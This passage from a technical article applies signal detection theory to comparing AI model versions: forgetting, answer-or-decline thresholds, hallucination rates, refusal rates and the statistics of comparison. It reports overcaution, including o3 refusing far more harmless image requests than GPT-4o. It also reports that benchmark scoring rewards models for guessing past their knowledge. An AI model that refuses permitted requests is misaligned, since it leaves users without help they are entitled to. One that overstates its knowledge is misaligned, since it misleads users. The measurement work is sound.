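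Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. Recall of the old facts recovered before it began to erode when the new facts were random ones about invented people, but it never recovered on its own when they were about real products and their manufacturers. In the second case, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model therefore still held most of the old knowledge after further training on real facts but could not recall it. This result comes from one small model, and the researchers expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker with more realistic data.

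In commercially relevant models, losses seem to be modest but uneven. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. It counted the questions that a model got right before the training and wrong afterwards, because an average can hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved. Larger models forgot less.

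To allow for lucky guesses, Harmon and colleagues subtract the number of changes from right to wrong that chance would produce. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies before and after training, and each question has k options, that share is

(1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) / (k − 1)

The formula assumes that a model without knowledge picks evenly among the options, which is false if the model has a default guess. On the 500 primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, so at least 95.2% of the answers changed from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 2.3 points for chance and counts about 93% of the answers as forgotten, although a switch from "prime" to "composite" could produce the same figures with no loss of knowledge. Even with the correction for chance, the test therefore needs to include composites as well as primes.

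Harmon and colleagues also warn that their measure can count knowledge as lost when the test only failed to elicit it. Some models given extra training on code answered a question such as "Who was the president of the US?" and then wrote code, sometimes containing further answers. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

Hosted models can also get worse without retraining. A provider may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which can reduce accuracy. A fault in the surrounding software may make an unchanged model's answers worse, as when a bug in Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning. Neither problem requires more training to fix, so testers should rule out both before they look for forgetting.

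### Testing whether a skill comes back

A common test for hidden knowledge is to retrain the new version briefly on some of the old material. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that one to three passes through 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse spurious forgetting, while real forgetting takes extensive retraining on the full data. These numbers are a rough guide at best, since the amount of retraining needed depends on the task and the model.

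For facts, the retraining test is convincing if the retraining examples and the test questions cover different facts. A model can't learn one person's home city from examples about other people, so if it can recall that city again after retraining, it must have kept the knowledge.

Yes/no skills are harder to test this way because the training examples can teach a general rule. In Laubrock's training study, about 2,000 labelled judgments took OLMo 2 from no useful skill at recognising AI-written news to almost perfect answers. If an earlier version had been good at this, a tester could have mistaken the new learning for recovery of the old skill. A comparable model that never had the skill should therefore get the same brief training as a control. If it improves just as fast, the experiment gives little evidence about what the updated version had kept.

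Names for these effects can imply more than the evidence supports. *SEFE* (2025) uses the term "superficial forgetting" and notes that, unlike "spurious forgetting", this term makes no assumption about whether the knowledge survives or the performance can recover. It is therefore a safer term to start with when nobody has yet tried to reverse a drop in performance.

### Does fine-tuning change only behaviour?

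Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's behaviour and leaves its capabilities alone. In the FLIPACT experiments, fine-tuning on a few hundred questions did almost exactly this, moving the criterion and leaving AUC nearly unchanged. The sudden collapses in the forgetting experiments also support their argument, because most of the knowledge was still intact.

However, the claim is too strong as a general rule. Palit and colleagues found that each fact also erodes slowly as training continues, and that this loss did not reverse. The drops in mathematics and code scores that Thede and colleagues measured may include the same kind of loss, although nobody has tested whether those scores would recover. Fine-tuning can also add skill, as training on FLIPACT's correct answers did, at least for questions of that type.

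The claim also depends on what counts as a capability. If it means what a model can do with suitable prompting, information that only a probe can find doesn't qualify. Laubrock tried to bring out the hidden information about authorship by putting up to 16 correctly labelled texts in the prompt. This helped most models, but in all five comparisons the post-trained version still did worse than its base model. With 16 examples, the base version of Gemma 3 4B had a d′ of 0.48 on the chat messages, and the post-trained version had a d′ of −0.27. A better prompt might close the gap, but until someone finds one, users of the post-trained model can't get at the information.

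## Versions that decline or refuse more often

When a model declines to answer, users also can't get the information it has learned. PersonQA is an OpenAI test with questions about publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and 33% wrongly, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. Perhaps o3 had learned more about people than o1 had, or perhaps it guessed where o1 replied "I don't know".

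Answering or declining is a yes/no decision, and so is refusing or complying with a request. The answer table applies to both:

| Decision | "Yes" means | Hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or decline | answering | answering a question the model gets right | answering a question the model gets wrong |
| Refuse or comply | refusing | refusing a harmful request | refusing a harmless request |

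Whether a request is harmful does not depend on which model receives it, but a question is worth answering only if the particular model would get it right. For questions, the base rate, b, is therefore the share that the model would get right if it had to answer all of them, which is the closest thing to a measure of its knowledge. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model's decisions to answer separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The criterion, c, measures how high the model's confidence must be before it answers.

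Test reports usually give the shares of correct and wrong answers:

correct = b × H

wrong = (1 − b) × F

The remaining questions are those the model declined. There are three unknowns (b, H and F) and only two numbers to find them from.

### More attempts by o3

The PersonQA figures come from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI (2025) released with o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring "accuracy on attempted answers", but it defines accuracy as whether the model answered the question correctly and the hallucination rate as how often it hallucinated, without limiting either to attempted answers. If both rates covered only attempted answers, they would add up to about 100%. They add up to 63% for o1 and 92% for o3, so they are probably shares of all questions. The models presumably declined the rest, although some replies may have been evasive or incomplete.

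On this reading, o3 attempted a share of the questions 29 percentage points higher than o1 did. Correct answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 17, so about 41% of the extra attempts were right, compared with 75% of o1's attempts. The 41% is a net figure, because the two models may also have given different answers to questions that both attempted. A lower threshold for answering would produce this pattern, because a model tends to decline the questions it is least sure of. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones.

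A change of threshold could account for the whole difference. Suppose that each model would have got 60.5% of the questions right if it had to answer all of them. Both then have a d′ of 1.0, and only the criterion differs. But o1's results fit other assumptions just as well:

| Model | Assumed score if it had to answer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.5% | 98% | 84% | 1.0 | −1.5 |
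| o1 | 60.5% | 78% | 41% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| o1 | 50% | 94% | 32% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| o1 | 70% | 67% | 53% | 0.4 | −0.3 |

If o1 would have scored 50%, o3 had more knowledge than o1 but was much worse at recognising its own errors. If o1 would have scored 70%, o3 had less knowledge.

Whether the extra attempts were worth making depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts L points, the extra attempts raise the score only when 12 is more than 17 × L, so L must be below about 0.71. o3 leads o1 by 59 to 47 on right answers alone, but o1 leads by 31 to 26 when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones.

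On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, and o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong. Because o3 declined almost no questions, 49% is roughly its score when it has to answer every question. Under the same condition, o1 could score anywhere from 47% to 56%, depending on how many of the 9% it declined it would have got right. The two-point lead therefore doesn't show that o3 has more factual knowledge than o1.

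### Similar accuracy, different error rates

A version that declines more often can look slightly worse on accuracy while making far fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these SimpleQA results for o4-mini and a newer small model:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy is two points lower than o4-mini's, but when it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The two-point gap is also small compared with the four-point difference between OpenAI's own accuracy figures for models named o4-mini. In the April system card, o4-mini got 20% of SimpleQA right and 79% wrong.

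The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a larger test, AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

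hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which is easy to confuse with the share of all answers that are wrong. It resembles the false-alarm rate but can be lower, because its denominator includes declined questions that the model would have answered correctly.

When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 88% to 50% compared with Gemini 3 Pro. The new model's accuracy was 53%, which the firm called comparable to the old one's. A later set of results, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, puts the older model's hallucination rate at 91% and gives both accuracies to more decimal places. The shares of all questions follow from these:

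| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 90.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 49.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% |

The newer version gave 17.8 points fewer wrong answers and lost only 0.7 points of correct ones. A higher threshold usually costs more correct answers than that. If both versions would have scored 56.5% when made to answer everything, d′ rose from 0.9 to 2.0, so the newer version was much better at declining the right questions. But if Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 63%, its d′ was also 0.9, and the improvement came from greater knowledge and a higher threshold. (A change of threshold alone could still fit if the evidence for right answers varied much more than the evidence for wrong ones.)

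On the same results page, the OpenAI models follow the pattern seen in the company's own tests. From o1 to o3, correct answers rose from 34.7% to 38.4% and wrong answers from 45.2% to 53.7%. GPT-5 mini at its high reasoning setting was within one percentage point of o4-mini's accuracy, but 41% of its answers were wrong, compared with 60% for o4-mini.

Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate must be above 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third lowest, at 8%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of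 zero. These figures are also not comparable with those for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, because version 1.1 of the test left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores without any change in the models.

The net score has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

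### Asking for a guess

Without a forced answer, testers can only say that a model's knowledge lies somewhere between two limits. The lower limit assumes that the model would get every declined question wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it would get them all right:

| Test | Model | Right, share of attempts | Possible score if it had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 75% | 47–84% |
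| PersonQA | o3 | 64% | 59–67% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 24–25% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 46% | 22–74% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 56–60% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 55–78% |

In every pair, the range for the model that declined more contains all or nearly all of the other model's range, so the ranges don't show which model is more capable. Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show this either, because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions.

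Telling the model to guess narrows the range to a single figure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) that GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy once the prompt told both to make their best guess. o4-mini had held a small lead because it guessed more often.

They also ran four larger models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without an instruction to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly without the instruction and 46% with it, while GPT-5 went from 49% to 50%. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 12 points to 4 when both were told to guess.

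The forced score is enough to calculate the three unknowns for Claude Opus 4.5. Without the instruction, it got 37% right, 30% wrong and declined 33%. The instruction added 9 points, so it was right on about 27% of the questions it had declined. Its hit rate was 0.37 / 0.46 = 0.80 and its false-alarm rate was 0.30 / 0.54 = 0.56, which gives a d′ of 0.7 and a c of −0.5. It leaned towards answering, although it declined far more often than GPT-5, and its decisions separated the questions it could answer correctly from those it could not only moderately well. The published figures for GPT-5 are too coarse for the same calculation, because it declined so rarely that, after rounding, its hit rate could be anywhere from 96% to 100%.

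This calculation assumes that the instruction changes only whether the model answers. But the instruction may also change which answer the model gives, so the forced score is only an estimate of how accurate the model would have been under the first prompt if it had answered every question.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring leads models to guess. They surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark each answer right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. Under this scoring, a guess can't lower a model's score and may raise it. Developers choose between models by these scores, so a version that declines when unsure is at a disadvantage.

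Penalising wrong answers removes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0, a model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − L × (1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive when p is above t = L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Penalties of this kind are an old idea from school examinations. The new proposal is to print the rule in the question, so that the model can take it into account, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues call such questions "open rubric".

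Their experiment shows how badly plain accuracy can mislead when the threshold moves. They had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the model declined. The weights stayed the same, so this check could not have removed any knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Right minus wrong, without and with the check | Accuracy when told to guess, without and with the check |
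|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 | 71%, 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 | 50%, 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 | 49%, 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 | 46%, 47% |

Judged by accuracy, Grok 4 with the check looks like a version that has lost 13 points of knowledge. It does better on right answers minus wrong ones, and also when the prompt tells it to guess. (In that case the check picks the better of two answers instead of declining.)

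Kalai and colleagues raise some objections to their own proposal. Users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a test with an unstated rule is closer to ordinary use. Some replies also don't fit the three categories, such as a hedged answer that begins "I would guess". *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, keeps its scoring rule hidden for a related reason. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but the systems see only the question. The study therefore measures how readily the products decline as shipped and doesn't test whether they could follow a stated rule.

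A more serious problem is that a model may respond to the invitation to decline but not to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints from four families of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have raised this share, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. In one checkpoint, the decisions on up to 40% of the questions were incompatible with following the rule consistently, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

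Moon also tested whether the models could apply the rule without having to estimate anything. The prompt contained a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, and the models had to decide whether to answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Their failure therefore can't come only from poor estimates of what they know.

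The four small models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Moon also cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined too often. It declined 47% of the questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident.

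Training can improve a model's ability to adjust its behavior to a stated confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a single trained model whose average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose with the confidence the prompt demanded. An earlier method had used randomly chosen thresholds and the matching penalties as rewards, but the paper argues that the size of these rewards did little to help the model distinguish between thresholds.

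Such training complicates version comparisons because a new version could score higher under a stated penalty by following the rule better, even if it knows no more than the old one and is no better at recognising its errors. A test that asks for a guess on every question is less affected, since the model has no threshold to apply. Using both kinds of prompt is more informative than using either alone, because the guesses provide an estimate of b and the penalised answers show how the model uses the option to decline.

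### Refusals under different system prompts

Refusals are easier to analyse because the tester knows which requests are harmful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth measured how system prompts change the refusals of 13 models. For each of eight kinds of system prompt, they wrote three prompts at each of three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might only tell the model to put safety first, an explicit one stated when to refuse, and the most detailed also said what to do in uncertain cases.

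Their analysis gives a partial η² for each factor. This is the share of the variation that the factor explains after the other factors have explained what they can:

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The type of prompt affected the criterion far more than it affected sensitivity. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while the direction of the change in sensitivity varied by model. Average sensitivity (d′) was 2.46 for prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence, the largest difference in average d′ that the researchers single out.

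Clearer instructions had a similar effect. The average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed ones, so the models refused more readily, but d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Telling the models more clearly when to refuse therefore made them refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

Differences in d′ came mostly from the models themselves. A provider or a customer can raise a product's refusal rate by editing its system prompt, without retraining the model. If a new version refuses more often and has a new system prompt, the prompt is an obvious possible cause of a change in c, but a less likely cause of a large change in d′.

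The evidence is weakest for the newest models. The ten open models each received 850 requests, but Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 each, to save money. Of the 28 requests that all 13 models received, 8 were harmful, so a different decision on one of them changes the hit rate under a given prompt by 12.5 points. Repeating the requests under 72 prompts adds replies but no new requests. The average d′ of 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 therefore doesn't establish which model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The main finding, that the kind of prompt affects c more than d′, also holds for the ten open models alone, with a partial η² of 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′.

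The grading is another weak point. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified each reply without seeing the request. One person checked 105 replies from the three newest models and agreed with the final label on 72. Most disagreements were about replies that offered safe help in place of what the user wanted. The analysis counts these replies and requests for clarification as non-refusals, so it scores a miss when a model answers a harmful request with a harmless alternative. A version that learned to redirect people instead of refusing outright would appear to have lost sensitivity.

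### Refusal rates in a system card

Developers publish similar rates when they release a model. The April 2025 system card for o3 reports "not_unsafe", the share of replies to harmful requests that did not violate OpenAI's policy, and "not_overrefuse", the share of harmless requests that the model complied with. Readers can roughly estimate d′ and c by using the first as the hit rate and 1 minus the second as the false-alarm rate. The estimate is rough because a safe reply counts as a hit even if the model did not refuse.

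From o1 to o3, the hit rate on OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests stayed at 92%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 14% to 16%. As a result, d′ fell from 2.49 to 2.40 and c from −0.16 to −0.21, but rounding in the published figures could account for both differences. The harmless requests came from OpenAI's standard set, so d′ and c have little meaning on their own, but they can be compared between the two versions because both faced the same requests.

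Refusals to generate images changed much more. These models can't draw natively, or in GPT-4o's case can, but all of them can decline a request for a picture:

| Model deciding whether to refuse | Harmful requests without unsafe output | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 14% | 2.83 | −0.34 |
| o3 | 98% | 45% | 2.18 | −0.96 |
| o4-mini | 98% | 36% | 2.41 | −0.85 |

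OpenAI concluded that the models "perform at parity". This is true of the harmful requests, but o3 refused three times as many harmless requests as GPT-4o. The criterion fell by 0.6, which means o3 was much more inclined to refuse.

The fall in d′ is less certain. If o3 had kept GPT-4o's d′ of 2.83 and only lowered its criterion until it refused 45% of harmless requests, it would have stopped 99.7% of the harmful ones. The published figure is 98%. The apparent loss of sensitivity comes entirely from this difference of less than two points, and the card doesn't give the number of requests. In a set of 100, the difference would be one or two requests. The figures also include OpenAI's other safeguards, such as filters that can block a picture regardless of the model's response. If those filters caught most of the harmful requests for every model, the hit rates would be a poor measure of the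 models' own refusals.

### Scores near 100%

On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, o3 scored 1.00 in 11 of 13 categories and o1 in 9. These scores show that neither model often gave a forbidden reply to these requests, but how low a failure rate they can establish depends on the number of requests. If a model passes all of n requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 requests and 10% for 30.

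The extremist propaganda category had only 30 requests. OpenAI explained in a note that o4-mini scored 0.93 because it refused 28 of them. The o3 model refused all 30, so the two models differed by two requests. If they were equally reliable and failed twice between them, both failures would fall on the same model about half the time.

Scores this high also can't separate sensitivity from the criterion. Suppose two versions refuse 14% and 45% of harmless requests, and both score 100% on harmful ones after rounding. If both had a d′ of 3.7, their true hit rates would be 99.56% and 99.98%, and only the criterion would differ. But the second version's hit rate could also be 99.56%, which would make its d′ 2.7. A table that reports proportions to two decimal places would print 1.00 in either case, as it would for a version that refused every request.

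Harder requests leave more room for differences. On OpenAI's harder set, o1 and o3 both averaged 92%, but o3 scored higher than o1 on requests for self-harm instructions (100% against 85%) and lower on threatening hate speech (82% against 91%). The card has no refusal rates for harmless requests on those two topics. The higher self-harm score may therefore mean that o3 recognised dangerous questions about self-harm better, or that it refused more questions about self-harm of any kind, including those from people looking for help.

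## Running and analysing a version comparison

A system card contains only the rates that its developer chose to publish. Testers who can query both versions can collect the rest themselves, as long as nothing but the version differs between the two runs. In order, the steps are:

1. Choose items with equal numbers of yes and no answers within each type of question, in matched pairs where possible. Write down in advance how large a change in d′ would matter.
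2. Request dated snapshots, and record the provider and the dates of testing.
3. Fix the system prompt, the wording, any solved examples, the order of the answer options, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limit on reply length.
4. Fix the answer parser and the grader, including the grader's own snapshot, and save every raw reply.
5. Run both versions on the same items in the same period, and run each version twice.
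6. Report the counts in all four cells of the answer table, plus declined and unreadable replies, for each type of question and each prompt.
7. Calculate d′ and c with the same correction for both versions, and give intervals for the changes.

The same setting can still affect the versions differently. Chen and colleagues found that the June GPT-3.5 sometimes reasoned about happy numbers for so long that it reached the reply limit before answering. Testing with a single fixed prompt compares only behaviour, so testers need several prompts to compare capability, including some adapted to the newer version.

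The second run shows how much the answers vary when the model stays the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, gave an unchanged Llama model 25,282 questions, then repeated the test once with the same command and three times with different hardware or serving software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware and the other requests in the queue.

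### Changes in the parser or grader

A parser can produce an apparent improvement as well as an apparent drop. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside LangChain, a software framework, on questions that required several Wikipedia searches. Exact matches with the correct answer rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In their printed example, the March version found the right answer but didn't use the format LangChain expected, so the program returned an error message. They offer this formatting failure as one explanation for the rise.

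On a yes/no test, the effect depends on how the program scores replies it can't read. Suppose that a model has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, and the parser fails on 30% of its replies, whatever the item:

| Scoring of unreadable replies | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.773 | 0.227 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Counted as "no" | 0.541 | 0.159 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Counted as wrong | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.21 | 0 |

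Counting unreadable replies as "no" makes the model appear more cautious and somewhat less skilled, while counting them as wrong makes it appear to have lost almost all its skill. Leaving them out works here only because the failures are random, so testers should also read a sample of them.

Scoring errors don't cancel if one version is wordier than the other. Cacioli traced 57% of the correct answers his scoring program missed to an incomplete list of accepted answers and 32% to wordy replies. He argued that this didn't affect his comparisons, because the same questions got the same wordy replies at every temperature. Replies from two model versions may differ much more. If both versions answer 60% of the questions correctly, but the program misses 10% of one version's correct answers and 30% of the other's, it will report scores of 54% and 42%.

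A change of grader, such as the suspected update of GPT-4o, is harder to notice because every reply still gets a score. Testers can guard against this by grading the saved replies from both model versions together, using a single dated snapshot of the grader, and adding a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. If the scores on the fixed set change between two dates, the grader has changed.

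Serving software can also lower a model's score. Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller in a spot check with different serving software, so they suspect a bug in the software they used first.

### Standard errors and sample size

If N₁ is the number of yes items and N₀ the number of no items, the usual approximation for the variance of d′ is

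variance = H(1 − H) / [N₁ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N₀ × φ(z(F))²]

and the standard error is its square root. At d′ = 1.5 and c = 0, with 200 items of each kind, each term is 0.175 / (200 × 0.0907) = 0.0097, which gives a standard error of 0.14.

If each version answers its own random set of items, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.20. A real change then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.55, to be detected in four out of five comparisons (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than a third of the model's sensitivity. With 1,000 items of each kind, the detectable change is about 0.25.

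A strong lean towards one answer makes d′ less precise. At c = 1, the standard error with 200 items of each kind rises from 0.14 to 0.18, mainly because the false-alarm rate is then estimated from only about eight false alarms. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) gives an example with 14 items of each kind. An observer with 10 hits and 4 false alarms has a d′ of 1.13 and a standard error of 0.50. With 13 hits and 9 false alarms, d′ is almost the same, at 1.10, but the standard error is 0.61 and the 95% interval includes zero.

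The formula is an approximation. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d′*, calculated the exact distribution and found the formula excellent when there are more than 100 items of each kind and d′ is no higher than 1. At higher values of d′, it can understate the variance by 10%, even in large samples. As d′ approaches 5, testers may need 1,000 items of each kind before the arbitrary correction for extreme rates stops mattering.

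Miller also shows why both versions should answer the same number of items. He simulated experiments in which every subject had a d′ of 2.56, but half the subjects had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, instead of the expected 2.5%.

### Pairing the answers by item

When both versions answer the same items, much of the luck in choosing items affects them equally. What matters is then how often their answers differ. If the two hit rates are equal and the versions disagree on a share f of the yes items, the variance of the difference between the hit rates is f / N₁. Dividing by φ(z(H))² converts this to the scale of d′, and the no items add a similar term. If the versions disagree on 10% of the items of each kind, this gives the following results for d′ = 1.5 and c = 0:

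| Items of each kind | Detectable change in d′, separate items | Detectable change in d′, same items |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A paired comparison with 200 items of each kind is therefore nearly as good as an unpaired one with 700 of each. Kübler and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. When accuracy is near 50% and the two versions disagree on 10% of the questions, treating their scores as independent makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large, which can hide a real loss.

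Their solution is a form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and ignores every item on which the versions agree. If neither version is better, the remaining items should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test is very sensitive to small changes. When they stored part of a Llama model's working memory at lower precision, accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but the remaining items split so unevenly that chance alone would produce such a result about once in 60,000 tries.

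For yes/no tests, McNemar's test should run separately on yes items and no items. Suppose that two versions answer 200 of each and change their answers as follows:

| Change between versions | Yes items | No items |
|---|---|---|
| From yes to no | 80 | 40 |
| From no to yes | 6 | 3 |

If the earlier version has 155 hits and 45 false alarms and the later one has 81 and 8, both rates have fallen by far more than chance would explain, but d′ is 1.51 for both. A single test on all 400 items would count 83 answers that became wrong and 46 that became right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided less than once in 1,000 tries. The test would correctly show that accuracy fell, but it would not be evidence of lost skill.

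### A regression for both changes

McNemar's test shows whether each rate changed, but doesn't estimate the change in d′. A probit regression does this, and can include differences between items and prompts. It predicts the probability of a "yes" from the correct answer, the version and their interaction:

P(yes) = Φ(β₀ + β₁T + β₂V + β₃TV)

T is +½ for yes items and −½ for no items, and V is 0 for the earlier version and 1 for the later one. For the earlier version, z(H) is β₀ + ½β₁ and z(F) is β₀ − ½β₁, so d′ is β₁ and c is −β₀. For the later version, d′ is β₁ + β₃ and c is −(β₀ + β₂). The change in d′ is therefore the interaction, β₃, and the change in c is −β₂, the version term with its sign reversed. In the worked example, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 0.

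Psychologists use the same model to compare groups of people. In *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia*, the group term shows whether students with and without dyslexia used different criteria. The interaction between group and whether a word was spelled correctly shows whether the two groups differed in telling right spellings from wrong ones. According to *Overcoming pain thresholds with multilevel models*, the basic regression gives exactly the same numbers as the answer table when the data are plain yes/no answers.

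The coding of T determines what the version term measures. Many analysts code yes items as 1 and no items as 0. *Bodily action penetrates affective perception* does this, and then has to combine two coefficients to get c. With this coding, the version term measures only the change in z(F). If d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.0 while c stayed at 0, the version term would be 0.25, and a careless reader would mistake it for a shift in criterion.

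Several answers to the same item are not independent, and neither are answers to the same prompt. A mixed model allows for this by giving each item and each prompt its own deviation from the average. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistics program R, a suitable model is

yes ~ truth * version + (1 | item) + (truth * version | prompt)

The last part lets d′, c and the changes in both vary between prompts. This variation is hard to estimate with only three or four prompts, so it's better to report the results for each prompt. Item effects also increase the scale of the estimates. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted model's d′ will be about 1.4 times the d′ from the pooled table, so testers shouldn't mix the two.

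Bootstrapping over items is a simpler way to get an interval. A program randomly draws new sets of yes items and no items from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the change in d′. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Both versions' answers to an item must stay together in each draw, or the benefit of pairing is lost. A matched pair of items should also be drawn as one unit.

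None of these methods removes the assumption of equal variance, so testers should compare d_a or AUC when two versions differ a lot in c. In the 11 human vision datasets in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, the average d′ from yes/no answers, which assumes equal variance, was 29% higher than d_a from confidence ratings. d′ overstated performance most in people with strict criteria.

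### Showing that a skill is intact

A change in d′ that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the skill is intact, because the test may have had too few items to detect a loss. To claim "no meaningful change", testers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin before seeing the results, say 0.3, and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −0.3 and 0.3. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 0.3 and one against a gain of 0.3.

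With 200 separate items of each kind, the 90% interval in the example extends 0.32 in each direction, so the versions would fail this test even if their measured d′ were identical. To pass four times out of five when nothing has changed, the comparison needs about 740 items of each kind, or about 210 if both versions answer the same items and disagree on 10%. If the later version's criterion has moved to 1, the number for separate items rises to about 1,000. Showing that skill is unchanged therefore takes more data when the criterion has shifted.

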